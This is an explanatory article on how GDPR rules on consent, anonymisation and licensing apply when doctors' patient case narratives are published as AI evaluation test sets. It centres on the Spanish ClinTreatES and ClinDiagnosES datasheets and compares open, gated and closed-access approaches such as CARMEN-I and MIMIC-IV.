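# Consent, anonymisation and the GDPR when patient cases are used to build AI test sets

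## How patient cases become a public test set

Developers of medical AI evaluate their systems with test sets, or benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or cases with reference answers. Testers put each question to a model, compare its output with the reference answer and report a score. Some medical test sets consist of examination questions. Others consist of case narratives, which are free-text accounts of one patient's history, findings, diagnosis or treatment. Case narratives are closer to a doctor's daily work, but they raise a difficulty that examination questions mostly do not, because each one describes a real person who may not know about the test.

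The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets rules for using information about identifiable living people, with stricter rules for health information. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information. It therefore matters whether a doctor who removes the name and record number from a case has made it anonymous, and who is responsible if not. There are roughly four views on what to do. Some people would publish de-identified cases openly, some would share them only with approved users, some would ask each patient first, and some would keep patient records out of test sets altogether.

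Two Spanish test sets, ClinTreatES and ClinDiagnosES, are small enough that one can follow every step from patient case to public test set. Both belong to La Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models for Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician. The paper *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) documents the ranking in unusual detail.

### From the hospital record to a score

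In an invented example, a 47-year-old woman from a small fishing town comes to an emergency department with double vision and a drooping eyelid, both worse in the evening. A neurologist diagnoses myasthenia gravis, an uncommon disease in which the body's own antibodies weaken the muscles, and prescribes pyridostigmine. The hospital now holds her name, address and record number, the date of each visit, the scans and the notes.

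Everything in the patient's record is personal data, which Article 4 of the GDPR defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A natural person is a human being, not a company. The patient is identifiable if someone can pick her out directly or indirectly, whether by a name or number or by facts about her body, genes or social circumstances. Because the record concerns her health, it is also special-category data, and Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception applies. The exceptions include medical care, explicit consent, and scientific research under a law that provides safeguards. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including storing, editing, sending and deleting it.

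Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis under at least one of the six grounds in Article 6: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, or the legitimate interests of whoever uses the data. A hospital can easily find both an exception and a legal basis for using data to treat its own patients. Testing software is a different purpose, so the controller must work out separately what permits it. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how the data is processed and is accountable for it. For the hospital's records, this is normally the hospital. If a doctor takes a case out for an outside project, the controller may be someone else, depending on who decided why and how to use the data.

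The neurologist now chooses this case and writes it up. A good test case has a clear answer but is somewhat difficult, so the choice tends to favour memorable patients, who are easier to recognise. *ClinSpEn-Clinical Cases*, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's description of a corpus of COVID-19 reports, notes that clinical cases can closely resemble electronic health records in form and content, yet are "often free of privacy-related issues". It recommends them as a substitute for records in training language software. A case is free of these issues only if somebody has dealt with them, and here the neurologist has to do so.

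The name and the record number are direct identifiers because each points to one person by itself. The age, the town, the date of the visit and the diagnosis are indirect identifiers, which help to pick someone out only in combination. De-identification means removing or replacing such details. It is a technical step that can be done well or badly, and it does not settle the legal status of the remaining text. Suppose the neurologist replaces the name with "case 17" and separately stores a private list that links the number to the patient. The text is then pseudonymised, meaning that nobody can link it to her without that additional information. It is still personal data, at least for whoever holds the list.

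Anonymous data are a stricter category. Article 4 of the GDPR does not define them, but under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the law, data are anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used. Even after the neurologist's deletions, a neighbour who remembers the eyelid and knows that the woman was in hospital that spring might recognise her. Editing the identifiable record also counts as processing personal data, even if the resulting text is anonymous.

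These definitions may change, because EU legislators are revising the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add an amendment on standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's report for the privacy association IAPP, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

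The neurologist then sends the edited text to a developer. The hospital still has the full record, and the neurologist has the edited text, a memory of the patient and perhaps the list. The developer has only the edited text, so it cannot compare it with the original to see what the neurologist took out or missed. The developer needs a legal basis for everything it does next with the text, unless the text is anonymous in the developer's hands.

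The developer then formats the case by splitting the narrative into a question and a reference answer. In a test of diagnosis, the question gives the history and findings, and the answer is the diagnosis, such as "myasthenia gravis". In a test of treatment, the question also includes the diagnosis, and the answer is the treatment plan. One patient can therefore supply two test items.

Before publishing, the developer usually attaches two documents. One is an open licence, a set of standard terms that lets anyone copy and reuse a work, sometimes on conditions. Both Spanish sets use CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, a licence drafted by the non-profit Creative Commons. It lets anyone share and adapt the material for non-commercial purposes if they credit the makers and release adaptations on the same terms. It is a copyright licence and, under its own terms, grants no privacy rights. A developer that waives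 its own claims over the wording still cannot waive the patient's interest in what the wording reveals.

The other document is a datasheet, a standard questionnaire in which the makers of a dataset describe its origin, contents, licence and ethics. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021). The makers know the data best, but nobody routinely checks what they write, and a datasheet's usefulness depends on how specific the answers are.

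Then the developer posts the file, most often on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets and AI models. After that, any number of people can hold copies. The developer can delete its own copy, and the host can take the page down, but neither can recall what others have downloaded. Web scrapers may also copy the cases into the text that companies use to train new models. Developers call this contamination and worry about it mainly because a model's scores are a poor measure of its ability if it has already seen the answers.

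Scoring is the last step. Grandury and colleagues give each model the clinical questions "zero-shot", meaning without worked examples. They score the answers by Semantic Answer Similarity, which uses a separate language model to estimate how close two texts are in meaning. "Probable ocular myasthenia" can therefore get credit against the reference "myasthenia gravis". The leaderboard then rescales each raw score as (raw − random) / (maximum − random), where "random" is the score expected from guessing. For free-text answers it sets "random" to zero, so the formula only divides the raw score by the maximum.

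The team ran 50 models with downloadable weights on the MareNostrum 5 supercomputer in Barcelona, so no model vendor needed to receive the questions in that round. It plans to add proprietary models, which companies usually offer only over the internet. Testing a model that way sends the text of every case to the company that runs it.

### ClinTreatES and ClinDiagnosES

The two sets came from a donation drive run by SomosNLP, a community of Spanish speakers who work on language technology. Its leader, María Grandury, explained in *The #Somos600M Project* (2024) that Spanish had few instruction datasets of its own and no open leaderboard for generative models, so developers relied on machine-translated English material. SomosNLP asked research groups and companies to donate evaluation sets and received 19 in two rounds. Three came from LenguajeNatural.AI, a language-technology start-up, and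 covered law, jokes and clinical cases.

Donors filled in an online form covering the language, country of origin, task, subject area (with "clinical or biomedical" as an option), number of examples and type of licence. A link to documentation was compulsory, and the form listed "ethical considerations" as one thing the documentation might contain. The form had no field for stating whether the data described real people, or whether those people had agreed.

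According to the datasheets that Grandury and colleagues print, LenguajeNatural.AI gathered the cases directly from doctors at European medical centres. The doctors work in eight specialties: cardiology, traumatology, emergency medicine, psychiatry, neurology, dermatology, anaesthesia, and ear, nose and throat medicine. ClinDiagnosES pairs each case description with its diagnosis and tests whether a model can reach it. ClinTreatES supplies the description and the diagnosis and tests whether a model can plan the treatment. Each set has 62 examples. The company put the texts into a standard template, did little other cleaning, and has no plans to update either set.

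The two sets are the same size and came from the same doctors in the same year, so they look very much like one group of cases that the company used twice, just as the invented patient above could supply two items. Grandury also listed the company's clinical donation as a single set, MedicalExpertES, for the "diagnosis and treatment of clinical cases in Spanish", and the 2025 paper still cites both sets under that name. The datasheets are not enough to confirm the overlap, but the number of patients may be as low as 62, or about eight for each specialty, so it would be a mistake to add the two figures and report 124 patients.

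The two clinical sets supply only 124 of the leaderboard's 149,782 examples, fewer than one in a thousand. But they account for about 9 per cent of a model's Spanish score, because the leaderboard averages that score over 22 tasks and each set counts as one. Within either set, a single case determines 1.6 per cent of the result. If the maker of a set later has to withdraw a case because the patient objects or somebody recognises her, this changes a test on which others have already reported scores.

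According to the datasheets, the cases were collected in 2024 and released in March 2024, which leaves three months at most for gathering, formatting and publishing them. That is feasible for a few dozen cases from willing doctors, especially if the doctors already had the narratives and the patients' agreement, but the datasheets do not record whether they did.

Grandury and colleagues advised the makers of sets created specially for the leaderboard, including both clinical sets, to release them "gated", so that users must request access on the host's website. Their reason was contamination, not patient protection. They name two sets whose makers took the advice, AQuAS and RagQuAS, both collections of general questions and answers. The makers of a third, the language test TELEIA, published an adaptation and kept the original private. The clinical sets are not in that list, and their datasheets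 mention no access restrictions. The lack of any mention in the datasheets proves little by itself, since the AQuAS datasheet doesn't mention restrictions either.

### What the datasheets record and what they omit

The two clinical datasheets have the same wording on ethics and law. The makers answer every question favourably, usually in a sentence or two.

| Subject | Answer in both datasheets | What the answer leaves out |
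|---|---|---|
| Anonymisation | Healthcare professionals removed personal details themselves, before they passed the cases to the company | The method, the kinds of detail they removed, and whether anyone checked the result |
| Consent | Patients learned the purpose in advance and consented to this use | The wording, who asked, and whether patients knew of open publication |
| Ethics review | Healthcare professionals ensured that the review was complete | The name of the committee, the date and any reference number |
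| Harm to patients | None, because the professionals anonymised the data | Any assessment of the risk that someone recognises a patient |
| GDPR | The set complies | The reason: no personal data, or a valid legal basis for using them |

The datasheets also do not name the medical centres or give the number of doctors who took part. They do not even name the countries, although national law adds its own rules on health data to the GDPR. They state that the makers kept the "raw" data, which for ClinTreatES means the clinical texts "as provided by the contributors". This probably means the texts as the doctors had already edited them. Either way, the original records would stay with the hospitals, so some people can still match many of these narratives to a patient.

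When asked whether the sets contain anything sensitive or confidential, the makers reply that they have removed all such information. This is odd, because the case narratives consist of symptoms, findings and diagnoses, some of them psychiatric. The answer makes sense only if "sensitive" means "identifying". The GDPR uses a broader meaning, which covers any information about an identifiable person's health.

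Part of the thinness comes from the questionnaire. The version that the leaderboard team used asks whether people "were told what the dataset would be used for" and whether they consented, so a plain yes is a complete reply. The longer version in *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese test set on the understanding of ethics, asks how consent was requested, what exact language people agreed to, whether they could revoke consent, and whether the dataset's impact on them was analysed, but *JETHICS* answers "N/A" to each of these.

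Some dataset makers describe their methods more fully. In PhysioNet's *Database Contributor Review*, for example, the makers of a collection with Spanish and Catalan dates explain how they split each date into its parts and shifted it by a random amount. A reader can check a procedure like that for weak points. The clinical datasheets describe nothing comparable, but this is only a gap in the documentation. Doctors may have followed a careful protocol, a colleague may have read every text a second time, and a hospital committee may hold a signed form for each patient, but the datasheet answers would not show any of this.

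The leaderboard has its own datasheet, which Grandury and colleagues adapted from the standard form. The answer to the GDPR question is again that the leaderboard complies. The answer is "Not applicable" to the questions of whether people knew of the data collection, whether anyone conducted an ethical review, whether people consented and whether they received privacy guarantees. Yet the leaderboard contains both clinical sets, whose makers answered yes to the same questions.

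A possible harmless explanation is that the team answered for the leaderboard as software that ranks models and left its contents to the individual datasheets. Another answer supports this, because the team denies that the leaderboard contains anything offensive even though one of its 66 datasets is OffendES, a corpus of 13,600 examples for detecting hate speech. But the leaderboard's datasheet also describes it as consisting of those datasets and counts their examples one by one. A reader who consulted only that datasheet would not learn that the leaderboard includes cases from real patients.

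The paper includes a general ethics warning that some of the datasets may result from practices that people could consider unethical, including potential violations of the law. The warning applies only to datasets made by third parties, so it does not cover the cases that LenguajeNatural.AI collected itself and donated.

### Anonymous cases and consenting patients

Each claim in the clinical datasheets is reassuring on its own, but the claims fit together awkwardly. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, and it treats consent as a ground for using personal data. If the 62 narratives are anonymous, the company did not need patients' consent to publish them, and "complies with GDPR" means only that the GDPR does not apply to them. If the company relies on consent, it is treating the narratives as personal data, or at least as data that might turn out to be personal.

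In that second case, consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and for health data it must also be explicit to lift the ban in Article 9. Patients may withdraw it at any time, but the datasheets give no address to which they could write, and the licensor cannot revoke a Creative Commons licence. Withdrawal is also hard to reconcile with the claim of anonymity. To remove a patient's case, somebody has to know which one it is. If the set is truly anonymous, the company cannot know, though the patient's doctor perhaps could.

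The makers do not seem to have ticked the consent box out of habit. LenguajeNatural.AI also made HumorQA, a collection of 51 jokes, and its datasheet for that set marks consent as "Not applicable" because the set involves no personal data. The same datasheet still states that the set complies with the GDPR. So the company claims GDPR compliance even where the law does not apply, but it explicitly claims consent for the clinical sets and not for the jokes.

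Both claims can be true, because they may refer to different moments. The doctors started with identifiable records and needed some justification for working on them, even if the finished text was anonymous. They may also have asked for permission for reasons of medical confidentiality or professional ethics, without considering the GDPR. The datasheets do not make clear which explanation applies. They state that patients consented to "this use", which could cover editing the record, transferring it to a company, testing AI models, or publishing it under an open licence. A patient might agree to the first three but refuse publication.

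## The case for open release of de-identified cases

People who favour open release start from the rule that the GDPR does not cover anonymous information. Once a case is anonymous, the GDPR does not stop anyone from copying it, publishing it or scoring a model on it. The law governs only the earlier steps, which take place inside the hospital while the doctor is still working on an identifiable record.

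If the hospital edits the cases, the company never receives names or record numbers, so it cannot leak them. De-identification software mostly looks for things like dates and surnames, but the neurologist who treated the woman with the drooping eyelid also knows whether anyone else in her town has the disease. Unlike anyone at the company, the neurologist can therefore judge whether the town, her age or a remark about her work needs to be removed.

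Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, rely on much the same argument for a set of 32 hard cases, most of them orthopaedic, on which they tested seven AI systems. Anurag Sharma, an orthopaedic surgeon, chose the cases from real practice and wrote the questions. The team reports removing "every direct and indirect identifier", including names, contact details, record numbers, dates of care, institution names and markings on the images. The team contacted no patients, and the paper does not mention consent or an ethics committee. Most of the doctors work in the Indian state of Rajasthan, so the GDPR probably does not apply to them, but a European team could make the same argument.

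A case can contain indirect identifiers and still be hard to trace to a patient. One published question describes a 33-year-old man with a pelvic injury from a road accident five days earlier, and another describes a 73-year-old woman who fell at home three years after a knee replacement. Age, sex and the time since an event are all indirect identifiers, but without a date, a town or a hospital, either description fits a great many people, and it is hard to see how a stranger would find the right one. Open release is safest for questions this short. A test of diagnosis usually needs a longer history, and each added detail reduces the number of people who fit.

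The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) calls clinical cases "often free of privacy-related issues" for a different reason. It is referring to case reports, and a published report has already been through an author and usually an editor, and is public whether or not a developer reuses it. The claim allows for exceptions, though, and the reasoning does not cover unpublished cases. The doctors who supplied cases for the two Spanish sets sent them directly to a company, and as far as the datasheets show, no editor read them first.

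Some legal commentators also defend a reading of the law that helps test-set makers. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, a July 2026 newsletter post, argues that whether data are anonymous depends on who holds them and what that holder could realistically do to identify the person. The EU's Court of Justice took this approach in EDPS v SRB, as did the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, in draft guidelines on anonymisation. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends excerpts from its records to an independent research institute that sets its own purposes and does not return the data. The institute may be unable to identify the patients even though the hospital can.

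The post also argues that treating too much data as personal is bad for privacy, and it calls the habit of viewing anonymisation and similar steps as suspect by default "regulatory hoarding". If anonymising a record brings no legal benefit, organisations have less reason to do it and may keep working with the full record. This is a good argument for letting doctors give edited cases to a company, but a weaker one for publishing them, because anyone can then read them, including the neighbour who remembers the eyelid. The post acknowledges that once somebody releases data publicly, "the risk universe expands".

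### Checking results in more languages

A public test set lets anyone rerun the test. This matters for La Leaderboard because two of its 50 models, both called LeniaChat, come from LenguajeNatural.AI, the company that donated the clinical sets. Grandury and colleagues publish the command that runs the evaluation, so a sceptic can download the 62 cases, repeat the test and read the reference answers. A doctor who reads those answers may also find errors in them.

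Sharma and colleagues give outsiders less to check. They report that the seven systems passed 47 of 224 attempts and that the best system passed 8 of 32 cases, but they publish only four of the cases, which account for 28 of the attempts. For the rest, readers have to trust the graders, who disclose that they may offer evaluation on the hidden cases as a service.

Outsiders can check a public set for privacy failures too. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports an audit of CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images scraped from the web. The auditors found credit card and passport numbers and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés. They could do this only because the collection was open. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of a similar collection, opposes withdrawing a dataset after an audit, because researchers can then no longer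 study it and the underlying problems remain. A set of 62 case narratives is much easier to check than billions of captions, since one person can read it in a day. The drawback is that by the time an outsider finds a patient's name, other people have already downloaded it.

The shortage of clinical text in languages other than English adds to the case for publishing de-identified cases. *Multilingual Artificial Datasets for AI-Driven Cardiology* (2026) attributes the shortage to privacy concerns and limited sharing, and notes that hospitals, unlike clinical researchers, work in local languages. A model that does well on English cases may still misread a Spanish discharge note, and an English test would not reveal the problem.

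Published case reports fill part of the gap. *Low-resource Information Extraction with the European Clinical Case Corpus* (2025) describes a free corpus in English, Italian, French, Spanish and Basque, which its makers later extended semi-automatically to four more languages. *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026) uses 2,900 cases from case-report papers to test models in Brazilian Portuguese and English, with a separate evaluation for tropical countries. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026) presents a contest in summarising case reports in 15 languages, and anyone can download 1,000 full reports in each language from BSC's *Test Dataset* page.

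Medical journals are unlikely to have supplied a thousand original reports each in Catalan and Norwegian, so many of these texts are probably translations. Translations test whether a model knows the vocabulary, but they are less useful for testing whether it can follow the way a doctor in Bilbao writes up a patient. A small set that comes straight from doctors may therefore be more useful than its size suggests.

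### Copies that outlive a takedown

The main objection is that nobody can undo a release. A patient may recognise herself, or a doctor may notice a missed place name, after other people have copied and adapted the file.

The Spanish Clinical Case Corpus (SPACCC), a collection of 1,000 case reports from Spanish medical publications, shows how copies of released cases spread. The original is on Zenodo, a public research archive. According to the *Dataset Card for SPACCC (Original Documents)*, another group has reposted all 1,000 documents on Hugging Face under a Creative Commons licence. An unofficial mirror of Hugging Face carries the same page, and another Hugging Face dataset merges four annotated versions of the cases.

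Developers also build larger collections from sets like these. *Advancing Spanish clinical language understanding through domain-adaptive pretraining* (García Subies, Barbero Jiménez and Martínez Fernández, 2026) describes a corpus that combines cases from medical journals with annotated corpora from earlier research contests, and a language model trained on it. The download page for the corpus, Instituto de Ingeniería del Conocimiento's *ClinText-SP*, lists the MIT licence, a software licence with almost no conditions. This is ordinary reuse, which open licences exist to allow. But a patient who wanted her case removed would have to find every copy, and she could do nothing about a model already trained on it.

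Copies of a dataset can stay in use after its makers withdraw it. *Multimodal datasets* reports a study by Peng and colleagues of three withdrawn image datasets, DukeMTMC, MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. All three were still available on file-sharing sites and inside derived datasets, and months after the withdrawals researchers had used them hundreds of times in published papers.

An earlier count had found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, but *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using it in December 2022. However, that figure came from searching Google for the dataset's name, which would miss any project that uses the data without naming it. Withdrawal is also less effective when a dataset's makers keep quiet about it. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*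 (2024) cites a review of six prominent retractions in which three makers gave no reason, which left users unsure whether they could keep using the data.

If the narratives are personal data and the developer has to erase them after publishing them, Article 17 of the GDPR also requires the developer to take reasonable steps to inform others who are using them. With an open download, the developer has no list of people to inform.

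### What a Creative Commons licence grants

The Creative Commons licence on the Spanish sets makes copies harder to recall. The licensor may stop distributing the material at any time, but everyone who already has a copy keeps the rights it grants, and so does anyone they pass it to.

That permission mainly concerns copyright. Section 2(b)(1) excludes moral rights, such as an author's right to object to distortion of a work, and "publicity, privacy, and/or other similar personality rights". The licensor does agree not to assert any such rights of its own, as far as reuse requires. For example, Creative Commons explains that someone who licenses a photograph of herself cannot later invoke privacy to stop its circulation. According to Creative Commons, all the version 4.0 licences contain the same waiver, so it applies to the Spanish sets.

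But the waiver binds only the licensor, so the patient keeps her rights. Anyone who reuses the text has to seek her permission if those rights are relevant to the use. Creative Commons recommends that licensors who know of such rights mark the material to warn users. The Spanish datasheets contain no warning, which is consistent with their claim that the doctors removed all personal details. The licence does not guarantee that claim, since Section 5 offers the material "as-is", with no warranty of accuracy or freedom from hidden defects.

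The developer also may not have the right to license the text. Creative Commons advises people to license only material that they own or have authority to license. The patient normally has no copyright in a doctor's description of her. A neurologist who writes a fresh narrative is its author, but the hospital may own what its staff write at work, depending on national law and the employment contract. If the neurologist pastes in a radiologist's report, somebody else may own that part.

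LenguajeNatural.AI received its narratives from doctors, so it presumably needed permission from each doctor or hospital. It may have that permission, but the datasheets do not mention it. Ownership has restricted a medical corpus before. *PARHAF, a human-authored corpus of clinical reports for fictitious patients in French* (2026) reports that the makers of JSynCC extracted 400 operative reports and 470 case reports from textbooks, but cannot distribute them freely because of rights in the textbooks.

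Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts, so a bare list of symptoms and test results may not qualify. A Creative Commons licence has no effect where neither copyright nor a similar right exists. The licence's ban on commercial use would then bind nobody, unless the collection qualified for the EU's separate protection of databases.

### Scraping and the EDPB's draft

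Cases also spread without anyone choosing to copy them, because companies scrape the web for training data. Sharma and colleagues withheld 28 of their cases for this reason, writing that "a case whose answer is public measures memorisation the next time it is used". The withheld set is not completely hidden, however, because one of its multiple-choice questions concerns the same patient and X-ray as a public question. They also typed all the cases into the systems' consumer versions and saved each conversation as a link that, they write, anyone can replay. Unless they keep the links to the withheld cases private, those cases are public too.

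Patients have more reason to worry about losing control of their images than about a spoiled test. The AI Incident Database reproduces a 2022 report by the news site Ars Technica about Lapine, an artist who found private medical photographs of herself in LAION, a huge collection of scraped images. The reporters found thousands of similar pictures from other patients' records. Lapine's name was not linked to the photographs, but she had no way to have them removed.

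The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out what European regulators expect of private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, or that reuse a dataset somebody else has scraped. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026. The guidelines affect patient cases only if the text is still personal data.

Before collecting anything, anyone scraping data should consider synthetic data, define precise collection criteria, and exclude sites that inherently hold certain sensitive data. They should also avoid sites that exclude scrapers, for example through robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should not access. During and after collection, they should filter out details with a recognisable format, such as telephone and social security numbers, and anonymise or pseudonymise the rest where feasible.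 Format filters add little protection to a case narrative, because the doctor has already deleted the telephone number and the combination of age, job and rare disease might still identify the patient.

The scraper also needs a legal basis. The EDPB thinks consent is unrealistic at this scale, which in practice leaves the scraper's legitimate interests, weighed against those of the people in the data. One factor is whether those people could expect scraping on that kind of site, and the draft mentions dataset-sharing sites as one kind to consider. People who published the data themselves are more likely to expect reuse. *Privacy in Image Datasets* (2026) describes families who choose to post pregnancy ultrasounds online as announcements, whereas a patient in a test set did not post anything and may not know the set exists.

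Health data also need an exception under Article 9, and the draft makes a limited allowance for data that a scraper collects unintentionally. This allowance is based on GC and Others, a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice applied the ban on processing sensitive data to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A scraper qualifies only if its activity resembles a search engine's, it collects the health data only incidentally, it cannot reliably tell in advance that they are there, and it takes steps to stop them spreading. A crawler that collects ClinTreatES along with millions of other pages might qualify, but a company that downloads it because it wants clinical text would not.

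Scrapers must delete health data as soon as they identify it, or when the person concerned makes a plausible request. But a patient who makes such a request must identify herself as the patient in the case, which gives the company the link her doctor removed. The EDPB also accepts that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a model after training, and for now it relies on filters that block the model's output. *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the draft, places the most interesting questions in the gap between the difficulties the EDPB admits and the duties it imposes anyway.

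### Ways to limit the damage

Defenders of open release can partly answer this by noting that a set of 62 cases involves few people, so a second doctor can check every text before publication. But a small set does not protect a patient whose case is recognisable. Since doctors tend to pick memorable cases for tests, a hand-picked set may also contain a higher proportion of recognisable patients than a bulk export of routine records.

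Old cases are safer in some ways, because neighbours forget and the GDPR protects only living people. LenguajeNatural.AI did not have this advantage, since it collected and released its cases within about three months. But *Context Is Not a Loophole* notes the EDPB's warning that the risk of re-identification increases over time. Treatments also change, so an old case may come with a reference answer that a doctor today would mark wrong.

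A gated download keeps most crawlers out and gives the makers a list of users. One safeguard in the EDPB's web-scraping draft is for scrapers to leave out personal data behind a login. But a gate works badly with an open licence. AQuAS, the question-and-answer set, is gated but also licensed under CC BY-NC-SA. Anyone who gets through the gate may post an ungated copy elsewhere for non-commercial use, and the licence forbids them to add restrictions of their own. This may be good enough against contamination, since few users will bother to repost a test. To protect patients, makers would need an agreement that bans redistribution, and the release would then no longer be open. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test set, is partly open. Its makers publish some cases with scoring criteria and give researchers all 2,500 on request, under an agreement.

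Makers of a test set can also withdraw single cases and issue a new version. *BabelFake* (2026) describes a collection of real and faked recordings for testing deepfake detectors. When a participant withdraws, the collection's makers will delete the original recordings and every sample derived from that person's face or voice, and leave the person out of all later versions. They will then notify everyone who has the set, and those users must delete their copies. A hospital or company could do the same with a case narrative, and testers could state which version produced each score.

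*BabelFake*'s makers can notify users because they approve each researcher, record who received the data and bind them by an agreement. After an open release, a new version can leave the case out, but copies already downloaded will still contain it. LenguajeNatural.AI plans no updates to either Spanish set, so a patient who objected would first have to persuade the company to make a new version.

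## The case for controlled access

After an open release, nobody can tell a patient who objects how many copies of her case exist or who holds them. Supporters of controlled access would therefore give de-identified cases only to users who have identified themselves, explained their purpose and accepted rules. They also doubt that anyone can be certain a clinical text contains no clues to the patient's identity. The maintainers of MIMIC, a large US collection of hospital records, tell users that the records need careful handling even after de-identification because they describe patients' care in detail.

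In the invented case of the woman with the drooping eyelid, the person most likely to recognise her is a neighbour, who probably has no interest in medical AI. Requiring an application form and a training course would keep nearly all such readers away while still giving researchers the full text. The legal effect is smaller, because a contract can forbid users to identify the patient but does not by itself make the text anonymous. The hospital may therefore still need a legal basis for sharing it.

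### Hospital records for approved researchers

Access to CARMEN-I, a Spanish and Catalan collection, is restricted even though its makers shift dates by random amounts and the collection went through several rounds of checking. *CARMEN-I* (Farre Maduell, Lima-Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,000 documents that staff at Hospital Clínic in Barcelona wrote between March 2020 and March 2022, selected from the records of 6,811 patients with COVID-19.

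Anonymisation began with software that marked likely identifiers. Linguists checked and corrected the marks using the guidelines for an earlier Spanish de-identification corpus. Clinicians and computational linguists then verified that the team had masked every sensitive item by replacing it with a label for its type, such as "DATE" for "3/2/2022". Next, clinicians at the hospital read each masked report before admitting it to the corpus. They confirmed the marked items and looked for indirect clues to the patient's identity, such as an extremely rare disease or an uncommon combination of illnesses.

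The team also made a version that replaces the labels with invented but plausible details. It reads more like a real record, and readers cannot easily tell any genuine date the team missed from the invented ones. The team marked 8,228 items in total, about four per document, including 5,384 dates, 815 ages and 458 mentions of patients' gender.

The clinicians' reading is the most useful step for anyone making a test set. Software can find a date, but noticing that very few people have a particular pair of diseases takes medical knowledge. The drawback is that the case of the woman with myasthenia gravis might well fail this check, although unusual cases like hers make good test questions.

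CARMEN-I also contains few complete cases. Imaging reports make up 1,201 of the documents. Another 789 are single sections of discharge or referral letters, such as the medical history or treatment plan, because the full letters were too long. This probably lowers the risk that patients will be recognised, but it makes the corpus better suited to testing whether software can extract diseases and drugs from a text than to testing whether a model can reach a diagnosis.

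The hospital's research ethics committee waived individual consent because the project did not affect anyone's care and the team had anonymised all protected health information. On that reasoning, the team could have posted the files openly. Instead, it used PhysioNet, an online archive of medical research data run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Under the access policy for the first release, users need an approved account, a training course and a signed agreement, and must submit each study to the team for review.

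When Farre Maduell and colleagues (2023) published that release, they explained that registration would also let them tell patients how people were using the data. They described the corpus as available under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial reuse and adaptation, which is hard to reconcile with reviewing every study. The 2026 description no longer includes that passage. Users must still report any expression that might identify someone.

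MIMIC-IV is much larger and somewhat easier to access. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes records of 364,627 patients who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit at a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2022. The team removed the identifiers listed in HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and shifted each patient's dates by a single random amount into the years 2100 to 2200, which keeps the intervals between events correct. The hospital's review board waived consent. Users need the account, the course and the signature, but not a separate review of each study.

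PhysioNet's required agreement for such datasets has ten terms. Users promise not to try to identify anyone, not to share access, and to use the data only for lawful scientific research. They must report the location of anything that might identify a person and, if they publish results openly, release their code. Either side may end the agreement at any time, but the user's obligations continue afterwards. However, no term requires users to delete their files. If a patient objected, PhysioNet could contact every approved user, but it would need some other ground to make them erase their copies.

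PhysioNet also tries to prevent the kind of spread that followed the release of the Spanish case-report corpus SPACCC. Its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) call for treating any dataset or model derived from MIMIC as sensitive. Anyone sharing one should do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement.

### A test built from 2,400 emergency patients

*MIMIC-IV-Ext Clinical Decision Making* (Hager, Jungmann and Rueckert, 2024) is one such derivative, which tests diagnosis and treatment. It covers 2,400 patients with one of four causes of abdominal pain: 957 with appendicitis, 648 with an inflamed gallbladder, 538 with pancreatitis and 257 with diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall). It excludes patients whose history already named the disease, usually because they had come from another hospital with a diagnosis. It also omits the radiologists' conclusions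 and blanks out any mention of the disease in the remaining text.

A model first receives the history of the patient's illness. It must then request physical examinations, laboratory tests and scans from the testing software to see their results. Testers compare the model's diagnosis and treatment plan with the diagnosis the hospital's doctors made and the treatment they gave.

This test is closer to emergency medicine than a case description that already contains every relevant finding, as a ClinDiagnosES question presumably does. It also needs far more detail about real patients, including 138,788 laboratory results, which would be hard to justify publishing openly. Controlled access can therefore allow a better and safer test.

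### Records that stay inside a closed environment

Two European teams went further in 2026 and gave no outsiders access to the real texts. Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, tested language models on 1,664 questions about 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The questions covered, for example, the year of the first diagnosis and whether a patient had received treatment before surgery.

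The Finnish health authority pseudonymised the records before handing them over and kept sole control of the key, so the researchers treat them as personal data. They ran 14 models in an offline computing environment and published their code, the exact version of each model and some invented example records. The review board waived patients' consent.

Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues (2026), in *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data*, used 4,770 notes from Antwerp University Hospital and 100 from a general practice to build and test MedDeID, software that finds and replaces identifying details. This work required notes that still contained those details. The ethics committee waived consent here too. Unlike the makers of the two Spanish sets, the Belgian team names its legal basis (legitimate interests under Article 6) and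 its exception (scientific research under Article 9). It names the hospital as the controller and the university as a processor, which handles the data on the hospital's behalf.

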